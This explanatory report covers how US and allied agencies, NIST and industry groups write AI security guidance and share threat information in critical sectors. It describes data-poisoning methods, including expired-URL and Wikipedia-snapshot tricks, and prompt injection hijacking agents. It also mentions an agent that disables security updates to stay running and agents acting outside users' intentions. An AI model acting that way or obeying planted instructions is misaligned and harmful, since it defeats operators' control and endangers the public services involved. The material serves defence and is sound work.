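# How government agencies and industry groups set AI security standards and share threat information in critical sectors

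## Who sets AI security rules and what they share

Critical sectors are industries, such as finance, health care, energy and water, whose failure would endanger a country's safety or economy. American officials call them critical infrastructure, and presidential directives list 16. Private companies own much of this infrastructure. In its briefing *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the Congressional Research Service points out that the government therefore depends on those companies to pay for security and to report break-ins quickly, even when a report could hurt their reputation or bring legal trouble.

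Banks now use artificial intelligence (AI) to spot fraud, hospitals use it to read scans, and attackers use it too. In response, security agencies, standards bodies and companies work together to write rules for protecting AI systems and to share threat information. This information consists of facts that help others defend themselves, such as signs of an attack or a report of an incident. Most of this activity is American, though Britain and the European Union have their own arrangements.

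### Attacks on AI and attacks made with AI

Officials often use "AI security" for two different problems, one of which is attacks on AI systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence for the United States, defines the job on the web page of its AI security center, the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, as keeping AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". A system learns the wrong thing when an attacker poisons its training data with false examples. It does the wrong thing when someone feeds it a manipulated input, such as a document with hidden instructions. It reveals the wrong thing when an outsider extracts private data from it. Attackers may also steal the model itself.

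Suppose a bank trains a fraud-detection model on its past transactions. A criminal ring opens accounts and moves small sums for months in an odd but harmless pattern, which the bank's staff record as legitimate. After the bank retrains the model, the pattern counts as normal, and the ring uses it to move large sums. Nobody has broken into a computer and the code has no flaw to repair, so the bank has to find the misleading records and retrain the model.

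Attacks made with AI are the other problem, and their target may contain no AI. Suppose a water utility lets its engineers adjust pumps from home through a remote-access program. An attacker gives a capable AI model a copy of that program and asks it to look for a way in. If the model finds a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, the utility needs a repair from the program's maker, as it would have ten years ago, but it needs the repair much sooner.

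The speed at which AI models could find software flaws alarmed Washington in 2026. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) linked that June's executive order on AI and cybersecurity to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had exposed serious flaws. The same ability helps defenders, since a software maker can run the model on its own product first. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on who looks for flaws first and on how long operators take to install the fix, which may be a long time for a utility that cannot easily stop its pumps.

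The two problems require sharing different information. A warning to other banks about the poisoned fraud model has to describe the planted data and how the model behaved, and the people who can act on it are those who train or run such models. A warning about the remote-access program looks like any other vulnerability report and goes to the program's maker. The two problems overlap when someone steals a capable model and uses it to search for flaws.

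The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 guidelines on AI in critical infrastructure divide the risks into three categories, which SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks* lists: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or use of AI, which involve no attacker. Other official texts don't separate the two kinds of attack. The NSA, for example, justifies its AI security center by citing foreign adversaries' skill at "using and exploiting" the technology, a phrase that covers both.

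### What each agency and group knows

No single body has a full view of either problem. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates cybercrime, and victims bring it evidence such as ransom notes and payment records. It can also obtain warrants and question suspects, so it is often best placed to learn who carried out an attack.

The NSA knows more about what foreign governments are planning. It founded its AI security center in 2023 to protect AI in national security systems and in the companies that supply the military. It promises those companies advice that draws on intelligence. Much of that intelligence is secret, so the agency must remove anything that would expose its sources before sharing it with ordinary companies.

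Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018 as the civilian agency for cyber defense, inside the Department of Homeland Security. CISA coordinates protection across all 16 sectors, scans companies' systems for flaws at no charge, and funds a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Its breadth lets it notice the same flaw in a hospital and a dam. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports from spring 2025 that CISA could lose up to a third of its staff.

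The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, specializes in measurement. Its AI testing center, CAISI, makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and tests what their models can do in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden backdoors, according to its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center learns how different companies' models compare under similar tests, which a single developer can seldom find out.

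Officials have tried to pool some of this knowledge. In November 2024 CAISI's predecessor set up a task force to test AI models for national security risks, with members from the NSA, CISA, the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the task force drew on more than ten agencies, according to NIST's updated notice, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. NIST has also started a center for using AI to defend critical infrastructure. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, operates it (MITRE, 2025).

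Each sector also has one or sometimes two lead agencies, called sector risk management agencies. The Treasury covers finance, the Department of Health and Human Services covers hospitals, the Energy Department covers power and fuel, and the Environmental Protection Agency covers water. These agencies know how their industries work, such as which other services stop when a payment system goes down, but their grasp of AI is less certain. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that Homeland Security's guidance for their AI risk assessments did not have them fully measure how likely an attack was or how much harm it could do.

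Standards bodies are mostly private or international organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization, whose committees of engineers agree on technical specifications. Committee members know what manufacturers can build and what testers can check, so they avoid setting requirements that are impossible to meet. The committees tend to work slowly because they aim for consensus.

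An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is a members' organisation through which companies in one sector exchange threat information. Typically, one member's security staff notice something suspicious, such as a forged invoice with a malicious attachment, and send it to the center. Analysts compare it with other reports, remove the victim's name if the member wishes, and send a warning to the other members. ISACs also run exercises and operations centers. They receive early reports that the government often lacks, from companies that would rather tell their peers than an agency.

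The idea for information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) goes back to a 1998 directive by President Clinton on protecting critical infrastructure. The centers' national council listed 24 members in July 2025, but they differ widely. The food industry founded an ISAC in 2002, closed it in 2008 for lack of active users, and did not have another until 2023, when one opened inside the information technology industry's center. Space companies started theirs in 2019, although no president has designated space a critical sector. In March 2025, a center that serves state and local governments lost federal funding that made up half its operating budget for the rest of that fiscal year. An ISAC therefore needs active members and steady funding, and the ISAC that officials now plan for AI can be assessed on both.

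AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have information that others want. They know what their unreleased models can do, and they can see how customers use their services, so they may spot an attacker's experiments before any victim does. The government mostly has to ask for this information. Axios reported that the June 2026 order does not compel AI companies to share information about their latest models.

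That order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, shows that a single policy can involve many of these bodies. Its section on releasing the most capable models gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA joint tasks to complete within 60 days, in consultation with NIST's parent department and several White House officials. The order also provides for a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, as ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) noted.

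### From guidance to regulation

These bodies issue guidance, standards and regulations, which differ in strength. Guidance is agency advice that a company can ignore without breaking any rule. A standard is a specification agreed through a recognised standards process, precise enough for an outsider to check whether a product or company meets it. Regulation is legally binding, and a company that disobeys it risks a penalty.

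The 2024 Homeland Security guidelines are among the least binding AI security rules. They build on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary scheme with four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and they encourage infrastructure owners to follow it, as SC Media reported. A power company, for example, can use its own methods instead.

Pipelines show how an industry can move from voluntary security standards to binding rules. For years the Transportation Security Administration had the legal power to regulate pipeline operators' security but chose to work with them on voluntary standards. In 2021 criminals locked the Colonial Pipeline Company's computers and demanded a ransom, and the attack disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. Only then did the agency use its power to issue binding directives, which required operators to report cyber incidents, name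 a coordinator to deal with federal agencies and hand over the results of risk assessments.

Mandatory protections can also become voluntary. Congress let the federal anti-terrorism rules for chemical plants lapse in July 2023, and CISA could then only encourage the plants to keep the protections it had required.

Voluntary rules can gain force without a new law. A hospital can require in a contract that the supplier of its scan-reading software follow a named standard, and a supplier that falls short then faces a claim for breach. An insurer can ask about the same standard before pricing a cyber insurance policy. If a bank supervisor asks during an examination how the bank tests its fraud model, the bank has a strong reason to have an answer, even if the question is based only on guidance.

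Government purchasing is perhaps the strongest of these influences, because a company that wants the sale has to meet the buyer's terms. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal buying, to support the evaluation of AI models during procurement for USAi, a government AI platform. A developer can still decline a voluntary test, but it could lose sales if the test influences what the government buys.

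The Trump administration prefers less binding measures. At an event on September 29, 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). That makes contracts and procurement more important, since they may be the only way to make the guidance binding.

### The change from "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

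President Trump signed an order that day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which changed the names of several bodies in this field. The White House confirmed in an accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the order was meant to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Agencies are to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

The order changes almost nothing except the wording. It uses the existing legal definition of AI, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, and agencies do not need to rewrite older regulations or contracts. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set, so a bank's fraud filter counts as Super Intelligence in a federal memo. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical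 intellect beyond the best human minds, and a reader who takes the federal term in that sense will misread an agency's advice.

The NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. The U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Many of its publications still carry the initials CAISI.

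The State and Energy departments mix the two terms, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose changes to the wording of federal law. Dickey argues that the change is a practical nuisance for companies, because federal documents may use "SI" while statutes, contracts and their own supplier questionnaires use "AI".

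### Four questions for every case

Arrangements for writing rules and sharing warnings differ widely, and four questions make them easier to compare. The first is who leads. Companies join partly to talk to officials outside a regulatory setting, so an executive may speak less freely when the agency in charge can also fine the company.

The information that agencies, industry groups and companies share varies in usefulness and risk. A list of suspicious internet addresses is easy to share but soon goes out of date. A working method of attack is far more useful, but also far more dangerous if it leaks. It also matters whether information flows both ways, because companies that send reports and hear nothing back have little reason to continue.

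The third question is what protects organizations that share threat information. A company that admits to a weakness may have to pay to fix it, while its competitors benefit from the warning for free. Congress has passed laws to reduce such risks, but in March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the framework under which companies and agencies had held confidential talks on infrastructure since 2006. In early 2026 the press reported that the department was still finishing a replacement.

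Organisers can easily count members and published warnings, but prevented attacks are much harder to count. The Congressional Research Service found few rigorous studies of whether partnerships between government and industry work. A 2013 study it cites found that fewer than half of the 16 sectors had a strong community of participating companies. Participation was strongest where an industry had an active trade association and faced a specific threat that could hurt each member individually.

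## Joint guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and allied agencies

The NSA, CISA and allied agencies published four guides to securing AI systems between April 2024 and May 2026, and an appeal to company leaders in June 2026. All of this guidance is voluntary. The FBI co-wrote three of the guides. The regular foreign partners are the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, whose governments share intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance.

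### How an intelligence agency became an adviser

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center on September 28, 2023. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) reported that the center would bring together the agency's AI security activities. *NSA AI Security Center* (Schneier, 2023) noted that an NSA study had already identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. Nakasone expected foreign rivals, which had stolen American intellectual property for decades, to try to take the country's AI advances and corrupt its use of them.

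He planned to turn secret intelligence into public advice. The center would be the NSA's focal point for "leveraging foreign intelligence insights" as it helped write best practices, testing methods and risk frameworks, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center*. Suppose the NSA learns from an intercepted message that a foreign intelligence service copies model files from poorly protected backup servers. Publishing the message would reveal how the agency got it. The center can instead advise every company to encrypt its backups, without disclosing what prompted the advice.

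Outsiders can't easily judge how much the intelligence adds to the four guides, because the agencies don't mark which recommendations rest on secret information, and they took their examples from public research or made them up. The NSA, the FBI and CISA were more specific about an adversary in September 2026, when they issued an advisory accusing China-based companies of copying American models.

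Nakasone placed the new center inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private industry and foreign partners, according to AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). Within two months, these partnerships produced *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the NSA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and others released on November 27, 2023, according to the NSA's list of releases. The guidelines cover an AI system's design, development, deployment and daily operation, and the later guides add detail to parts of that outline.

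### Protecting the model and its data

In April 2024, the NSA's AI Security Center, CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of the other four Five Eyes countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. The guidance is for organisations that use their own computers or a private cloud to run a model someone else built. It covers a hospital that hosts such a model to read scans, but not one that sends its scans to a supplier's online service.

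Much of the advice is ordinary computer security, such as strong logins, encryption and prompt updates. The AI-specific advice starts with treating a new model as untrusted software. The organisation should inspect it in an isolated environment before connecting it to the main network, and store a digital fingerprint of each version so that staff can detect tampering. It should test the model again after any change and be able to return quickly to the last version that worked. Buyers should also require the developer to supply a threat model, an analysis of how an attacker might target the system.

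The agencies give special attention to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has, in effect, copied the model without paying for the computing power and data used to train it. The guide recommends keeping the weights in a separate, tightly restricted store and requiring two people to approve access.

Thirteen months later, the same agencies, except Canada's, issued guidance on the data that models learn from. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) lists ten general practices, including recording where data came from, having people digitally sign any changes they make, and deleting old data securely. It then covers data from outside suppliers, deliberate poisoning, and data drift, the gradual change in real-world data that makes a trained model less accurate.

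The guidance gives examples of poisoning that cost little to carry out. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, some of which expire. An attacker can buy an expired address and put different content there, which anyone who later downloads the collection will receive. Researchers found that effective control of one such collection could cost as little as $60. Another technique targets the copies of Wikipedia that are released twice a month. Someone who edits pages just before a copy is made can get false text into it before volunteers correct the live site. The agencies cite an estimate that this could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. To defend against expired addresses, the publisher of a collection can attach a digital fingerprint to every item so that users can discard any that no longer match.

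The guide also offers a rule of thumb that slow changes in a model's behavior suggest drift, while abrupt ones suggest tampering. A patient attacker could defeat this rule. The criminal ring that slowly poisons a bank's fraud model would cause changes that look like drift. If the bank then applied the usual remedy for drift, retraining on recent data, the model would learn the planted pattern. The guide's advice to check new data as strictly as the original training data before using it would protect the bank better.

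The agencies concede that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods for filtering malicious material out of web-scale data. They ask developers of large models to filter it as well as they can and, ideally, to provide evidence that their filters work.

### AI in machinery that runs public services

Operational technology, or OT, consists of the devices and programs that monitor or control physical equipment. In a water system, it includes the sensors on the pumps, the small computers that open and close valves, and the screens where operators watch the pressure. When OT fails, a town can lose its water supply or receive improperly treated water.

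CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate led the work on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on December 3, 2025. The NSA's center, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Germany and the Netherlands joined them, as did companies that run or protect operational technology, including BP, Cisco, Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks.

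Engineers commonly picture an industrial network as a stack of levels, called the Purdue model. Sensors and motors are at the bottom, with the controllers that regulate them just above. The operators' screens and the databases that record how the whole site is running are higher up, and the company's office network is at the top. According to the guide, AI models that make numerical predictions typically work in the industrial levels, while large language models, which produce text, typically work in the office levels.

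Suppose a water utility wants a model to predict which of its 200 pumps will fail. The pumps already have sensors for vibration, temperature and electric current, and a database stores the readings. The guide works through a similar hypothetical case about an industrial generator, and the guide's four principles apply to the pumps with little change.

The first principle is to understand AI, including how it goes wrong. If the utility starts pumping mostly at night, the vibration patterns will change and a model trained on the old schedule may become less accurate. The model may also flag a pump without giving a reason, leaving the mechanic unsure whether to check the bearings or the motor. After a few years of relying on the model, staff may lose the ability to recognise a failing pump themselves. The agencies therefore recommend training staff to check the model's output by other means,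 such as a separate sensor or their own senses. They also want the utility to decide early which tasks belong to the model's maker, the pump supplier and the utility's own staff.

Under the second principle, to consider how AI would be used in the OT setting, the utility first decides whether it needs AI at all. An alarm that sounds when vibration passes a fixed limit might be enough, at lower cost and with fewer ways to fail. If the utility still prefers a model, it should set targets in advance. In the generator case, the operator wants 30 days' warning of a failure, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The operator also identifies replacing equipment too early as the main danger of a bad forecast.

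This principle also covers data and suppliers. Network diagrams and equipment lists would help an attacker plan a break-in, so the utility should guard them closely. Pressure and flow readings seem less sensitive because they soon go out of date, but a model trained on them may retain traces for much longer. The contract should require the supplier to explain what AI its product contains and where the model runs. It should also let the utility switch AI features off. The supplier should report any sign that the model can give improper advice.

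The agencies prefer a design in which the industrial network sends data out and the model has no permanent connection back in. The utility could copy the pump readings to a separate server every few minutes and run the model there. An intruder who took over the model could see the readings and falsify the forecasts, but would not gain a route to the pumps.

Under the third principle, the utility has to decide who is accountable for the model and how to test it. Senior managers, pump engineers and cybersecurity staff should all take part, and the model should go through the same audits as the utility's other systems. Testing starts away from live equipment. For example, the utility could run the model on last year's readings to see whether it would have caught the failures that occurred. The utility should also decide in advance how poor the results must be before it goes back to its old method.

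The fourth principle calls for human oversight and a safe way to fail. The model recommends a repair, and an engineer decides whether to order it through the utility's normal procedure. Staff should log the model's inputs and outputs, and they should know how often it is wrong compared with how often pumps fail. Suppose two of the 200 pumps fail in a typical month, and the model catches nine in ten failures but also flags 5% of the healthy pumps. It will raise about ten false alarms a month and fewer than two true ones. A model that sounds accurate can therefore send crews to healthy pumps most of the time, and they may start to ignore it.

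Failing safely is fairly simple here because the utility can go back to inspecting pumps on a fixed schedule. It is much harder if the utility later lets the model slow down or stop pumps by itself. The agencies urge caution with such active control because a problem can grow before an operator notices it, and they want points at which a person must step in. They also say large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings.

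The principles leave the operator to set the hardest numerical limits. The agencies don't state how many false alarms are too many or how accurate a forecast must be, and in the generator case they require only that erroneous alarms be rare. A large power company probably has engineers who can set those limits, but a small water utility may have to rely on its supplier, which has an interest in choosing limits its product can meet.

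### AI agents and an appeal to company leaders

The next guide covers AI agents, which use other software to carry out a task in several steps, often without a person approving each step. The Australian Signals Directorate, CISA, the NSA and the Canadian, British and New Zealand agencies released it on May 1, 2026, without the FBI. It was the Five Eyes countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically about agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

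The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks of agentic AI into five groups, starting with privileges. In one hypothetical case, a company gives an agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to handle purchasing. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's access and approves payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent appears to have acted.

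Poor design and configuration can make such an attack easier, for instance when a system checks an agent's permissions only once, at startup. An agent's own behavior is a separate risk, since an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Structural risks arise when agents depend on each other, so that one agent's error spreads to the rest. Accountability is also harder because a chain of agents may leave no clear record of which one caused a mistake.

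Above all, the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity and only the permissions its task requires. A person should approve any action that could do serious harm or would be hard to undo, and people rather than the agent should decide which actions those are. At the water utility, an agent could reasonably draft repair orders for an engineer to approve, but letting it restart a pump would be too risky.

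This advice already conflicts with practice. In their introduction, the agencies acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defense and support "mission-critical capabilities". These uses go well beyond low-risk tasks, but the guide does not set out separate, stricter rules for them.

The four guides are mostly about protecting AI systems. On June 22, 2026, six leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies, including those of the NSA and CISA, issued a statement about the other problem, attacks made with AI. They expected the most capable models to transform both attack and defense within months rather than years. They addressed NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) to boards and executives, who control budgets, and asked for five things:

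- fewer systems exposed to the internet
- faster installation of security fixes
- action on old equipment that its makers no longer support
- tighter control over who can reach critical systems
- plans for incidents, tested before one happens

The leaders wrote that these actions "are not new". That is defensible because attackers often enter through the same unpatched flaws whether or not they have a powerful AI model. But a utility that can rarely stop its pumps will find it hard to patch faster, and Cyber Daily's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* (2026) cited an expert who warned that patching alone would not solve the problem.

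In October 2026, CAISI, CISA, the NSA's center and others added guidance on incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intentions, especially during testing. They ask organisations to prepare for such incidents and report them (NSA, 2026).

### Does the advice work as a standard?

The agencies wrote the joint guides and chose which companies to consult, rather than going through a recognised standards process. They do not present the guides as standards. The OT principles carry a notice that they impose no requirements and that following them is voluntary. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encouraged infrastructure operators to review the data guide.

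A standard also needs to be precise, and the guidance is precise only in places. An auditor at the water utility could check whether the model has a connection back into the pump network, whether the logs distinguish the model from human users, and whether a written fallback plan exists. But the auditor would have trouble checking whether the utility provides "adequate transparency" or updates models "regularly", because two competent people could disagree about either.

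The agencies warn in the OT principles that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and in the guide to AI agents that the relevant standards are immature. Both documents refer readers to more formal work by NIST and industry standards groups. The guides can inform future standards and advise operators who must make decisions before those standards exist.

The guidance has had some influence on lawyers. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) told the law firm's clients that compliance expectations around AI agents would increase and that they should build "defensible records" of how they reduced the risks. A company that ignored public advice from six agencies might struggle to justify that to a court or a regulator after a break-in. The agencies also tell buyers to write security terms into their contracts with AI suppliers,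 which would make parts of the advice binding.

Operators' use of the guides is harder to measure because they create no certificate and no duty to report progress. According to Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, the security firm e2e-assure argued that protections for industrial equipment lag behind the official advice while attackers already exploit AI. The firm sells security services and so benefits from that conclusion, but the gap is plausible because industrial equipment stays in use for a long time.

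The volume of advice may discourage smaller operators. The guide to agents ends with a list of about 30 further resources, including two of the earlier joint guides. Many recommendations recur throughout the series, such as limiting access, keeping logs and having people approve important actions. National agencies also add their own advice. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice on agents, which referred readers back to the joint guide from May.

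The agencies partly answer this complaint by telling organisations to handle AI within their existing security programs instead of building separate ones. A bank that already controls access and keeps good logs therefore has less new work to do. A utility without those basics gets less help, because the guides don't rank their dozens of recommendations by cost or urgency. The June 2026 statement comes closest to a short list of priorities, but it contains almost nothing specific to AI systems.

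### The NSA reorganisation of 2026

The NSA, the source of much of this advice, is reorganizing. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, told staff about the plan in early September 2026. Five "mission centers" will replace the existing directorates and cover China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Rudd gave the agency 30 days to begin making the changes, and a former official expected the centers to be fully operational by January 2027.

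The plan leaves the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center's future unclear, according to Matishak. This matters for the joint guides because the AI security center is part of the Collaboration Center. The AI security center could move into the new AI mission center, join the cybersecurity one or stay where it is. The agency did not respond to Matishak's request for comment. NSA's web page about the AI security center still places it in the Collaboration Center. The page uses the "Super Intelligence" name, so someone has edited it since the renaming, but the sentence about location appears to date from 2023.

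The choice could affect companies. Rudd's main aim is to get intelligence to military users faster, and a center built around that might have less time for a water utility's supplier. But an AI center with its own chief could give AI more staff and attention than it had as part of a unit for working with industry.

Nakasone called the overhaul "probably necessary" but warned that its success would depend on how the NSA carried it out (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). He sits on OpenAI's board, so he also has a stake in how the agency deals with AI companies. There is some reason for his caution, since many current and former officials regard the agency's last restructuring on this scale, about a decade ago, as a failure that added to the bureaucratic confusion.

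## NIST and the industry standards groups

The NSA, CISA and their partners leave the more formal work on AI security to NIST and to standards groups in which companies do much of the drafting. NIST brings officials, engineers and vendors together, publishes drafts for them to criticize and issues a final text. It can't order private companies to do anything, so they adopt the text if they find it useful. Industry groups also write their own documents, often based on NIST's.

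Most of NIST's texts are guidelines rather than standards in the strict sense, because NIST decides the final wording itself instead of seeking a committee's agreement. Some still have more force than the joint guides. Federal agencies, for example, must use SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls.

### From concept paper to final text

NIST published a concept paper for its AI cybersecurity profile in February 2025 and discussed it at a public workshop that April. In August and September it held three working sessions, one on each main topic of the planned document. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) then wrote a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, and NIST took comments on it from December 16, 2025 to January 30, 2026. NIST planned to use the comments in preparing an initial public draft, which normally goes out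 for comment again before the final version.

NIST asked reviewers practical questions, such as whether a spreadsheet would be easier to use and which existing standards the profile should cite. It may have to release any comment under the Freedom of Information Act, so a rival or a journalist could learn what a company asked for. NIST also asks about patents, because a company that persuaded NIST to recommend its patented technique could charge everyone who followed the advice. NIST can require the patent holder to promise licenses on reasonable terms, with or without a fee.

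Developing these documents takes time. NIST took exactly a year to turn the public draft of its latest guide to handling cyber incidents into a final text, according to NIST's *Incident Response*. The AI profile is 22 months past its concept paper, and the preliminary draft of December 2025 appears to be the latest version. AI changes a good deal in that time, and participants at a second workshop in January 2026 discussed how to keep the profile stable, as NIST reported. The agency finished one edition of its taxonomy of attacks on AI in March 2025, and in November 2026 it asked for comments on a new draft that focuses on AI agents (NIST, 2026).

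### A profile of outcomes

The profile builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary scheme for managing cyber risk. The framework has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each function has a list of outcomes that an organisation should achieve, without instructions on how to do so. A profile sets priorities among these outcomes for a particular setting.

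Megas and colleagues list the priorities for three purposes side by side: protecting AI systems ("Secure"), using AI to protect a network ("Defend"), and resisting attacks made with AI ("Thwart"). The draft's tables run to about 70 pages.

One of the framework's outcomes, PR.DS-01, calls for an organisation to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its stored data. A hospital that hosts its own scan-reading model could apply this to the model's weights and training scans under "Secure". Under "Defend", it could apply it to the network records that an AI tool searches for signs of a break-in, since an intruder who altered those records could hide from the tool. Under "Thwart", it might check its backups more often, on the assumption that an attacker with a capable model will find a badly protected one within hours.

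The hospital would still have to work out which tools to buy and what to test. Participants in the January workshop asked for use cases, consistent terms and guidance tied to specific risks.

### Overlays for the control catalogue

NIST is trying to supply the missing detail with the overlays. SP 800-53 lists hundreds of controls in 20 families, such as access control and incident response. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one technology by selecting the controls that matter most and explaining how to apply them. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* traced the project to feedback at the first profile workshop.

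The planned overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST invited anyone interested to join a Slack channel and discuss the drafts with the project's leaders. For the developers' overlay, NIST (2025) proposed matching the catalogue's controls to two other NIST texts, on secure software development and on preventing misuse of powerful models. A developer could then see which of its controls already serve those purposes.

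Control SI-7 (SI stands for "system and information integrity") shows what an overlay can add. The control requires an organisation to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to its software, firmware and information. It leaves blanks for the items the organisation will check and what it will do when it finds a change. An overlay for predictive AI could suggest how to fill in these blanks. A bank might list its fraud model's weights, settings and training records, check their digital fingerprints before each retraining, and restore the last good version if one doesn't match.

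An auditor could check every part of that, which is a clear advantage over the joint guides. But the control would miss the slow poisoning of the fraud model. Nobody altered the payment records without permission, so all the fingerprints would match. The overlay would have to add a control on new training data.

NIST's public work has progressed furthest on predictive AI. In January 2026, it circulated an annotated outline for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models, and planned to turn it into two formal reports (NIST, 2026). That month, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (NIST, 2025), listed only one publication, the taxonomy of attacks. No overlay appears to have been finalised since.

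### Does an AI incident need its own guide?

SP 800-61 is NIST's guide for teams that respond to cyber incidents by finding the intruder, limiting the damage and restoring the systems. NIST finished the guide's third revision in April 2025. Three months later, the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST, including CAISI, to work with industry on adding AI to response standards and to the equipment that response teams carry. On May 14, 2026, NIST held a workshop in Gaithersburg, Maryland, on AI incidents, which drew more than 400 participants.

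Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, opened the day by asking whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from others, which was not obvious even to NIST. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked which real incidents would justify a change. Nelson co-wrote the latest revision of 800-61, which is for every organisation's response team and does not assume the team uses AI. If a criminal uses AI only to write a more convincing email, the victim's team has much the same cleanup to do as before. But if the AI system is the target, the team may not know what to look for.

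NIST proposed two workstreams. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI, such as data poisoning, model theft and hidden instructions. The other would develop recommendations for addressing harm from misuse or malfunction, particularly to national security and public safety. It would cover criminals who get a model's help with a weapon, foreign governments that run hacking operations through accounts with an AI company, and models that fail in power plants.

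NIST's division groups attacks made with AI with accidents, which makes some sense for an AI developer. The developer has to close the attacker's account or fix the model, and nobody has broken into its systems in either case. For the organisation under attack, however, an attack made with AI is an ordinary break-in. A single incident can also belong to both workstreams. If hidden instructions in an email lead a water utility's agent to shut down pumps, someone has attacked the agent and the agent has caused harm. The utility will want one plan that covers both.

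By November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) had announced a report on the day's findings and listed an update of SP 800-61 among the areas for future work. Other areas included helping model developers prepare for incidents, improving evidence collection, and clarifying the duties of developers, organisations that deploy AI, and users. The joint guidance on misbehaving agents came out in October, well before any revision of SP 800-61.

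### What the company speakers found missing

All three speakers in the session on attacks against AI came from companies that sell security or cloud services. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) drew on the work of the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers during incidents. He named three gaps. To illustrate them, suppose a bank's AI purchasing agent reads an invoice with hidden instructions and starts changing suppliers' payment details.

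The bank's first difficulty is the agent's identity. An agent uses its own passwords, keys and access tokens, and Saul found that these seldom appear on the lists that responders work from, so the team can't tell which systems the agent could reach or how to cut off its access. To find the harmful invoice, the team also needs a record of what the agent read and decided at each step. If the bank did not collect those records beforehand, it cannot recreate them.

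Then someone has to decide whether to stop the agent. Stopping it halfway through a batch of payments could leave the accounts in disorder, and Saul warned that such improvised measures can do more damage than the attacker. He advised companies to work out in advance the consequences of each shutdown and who may approve it. His slides included no figures on how often these gaps had made an incident worse.

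Two other speakers went further, according to the abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*. James Perry of CrowdStrike, a security company, called AI a fundamentally new challenge for responders because AI infrastructure is short-lived, complicated and often keeps no logs. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents, accepted the usual stages of response but found a weak point in each:

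- The signs of an attack may be in the model's reasoning rather than in network traffic.
- Responders have to contain an agent by limiting what it may do, because isolating part of the network is not enough.
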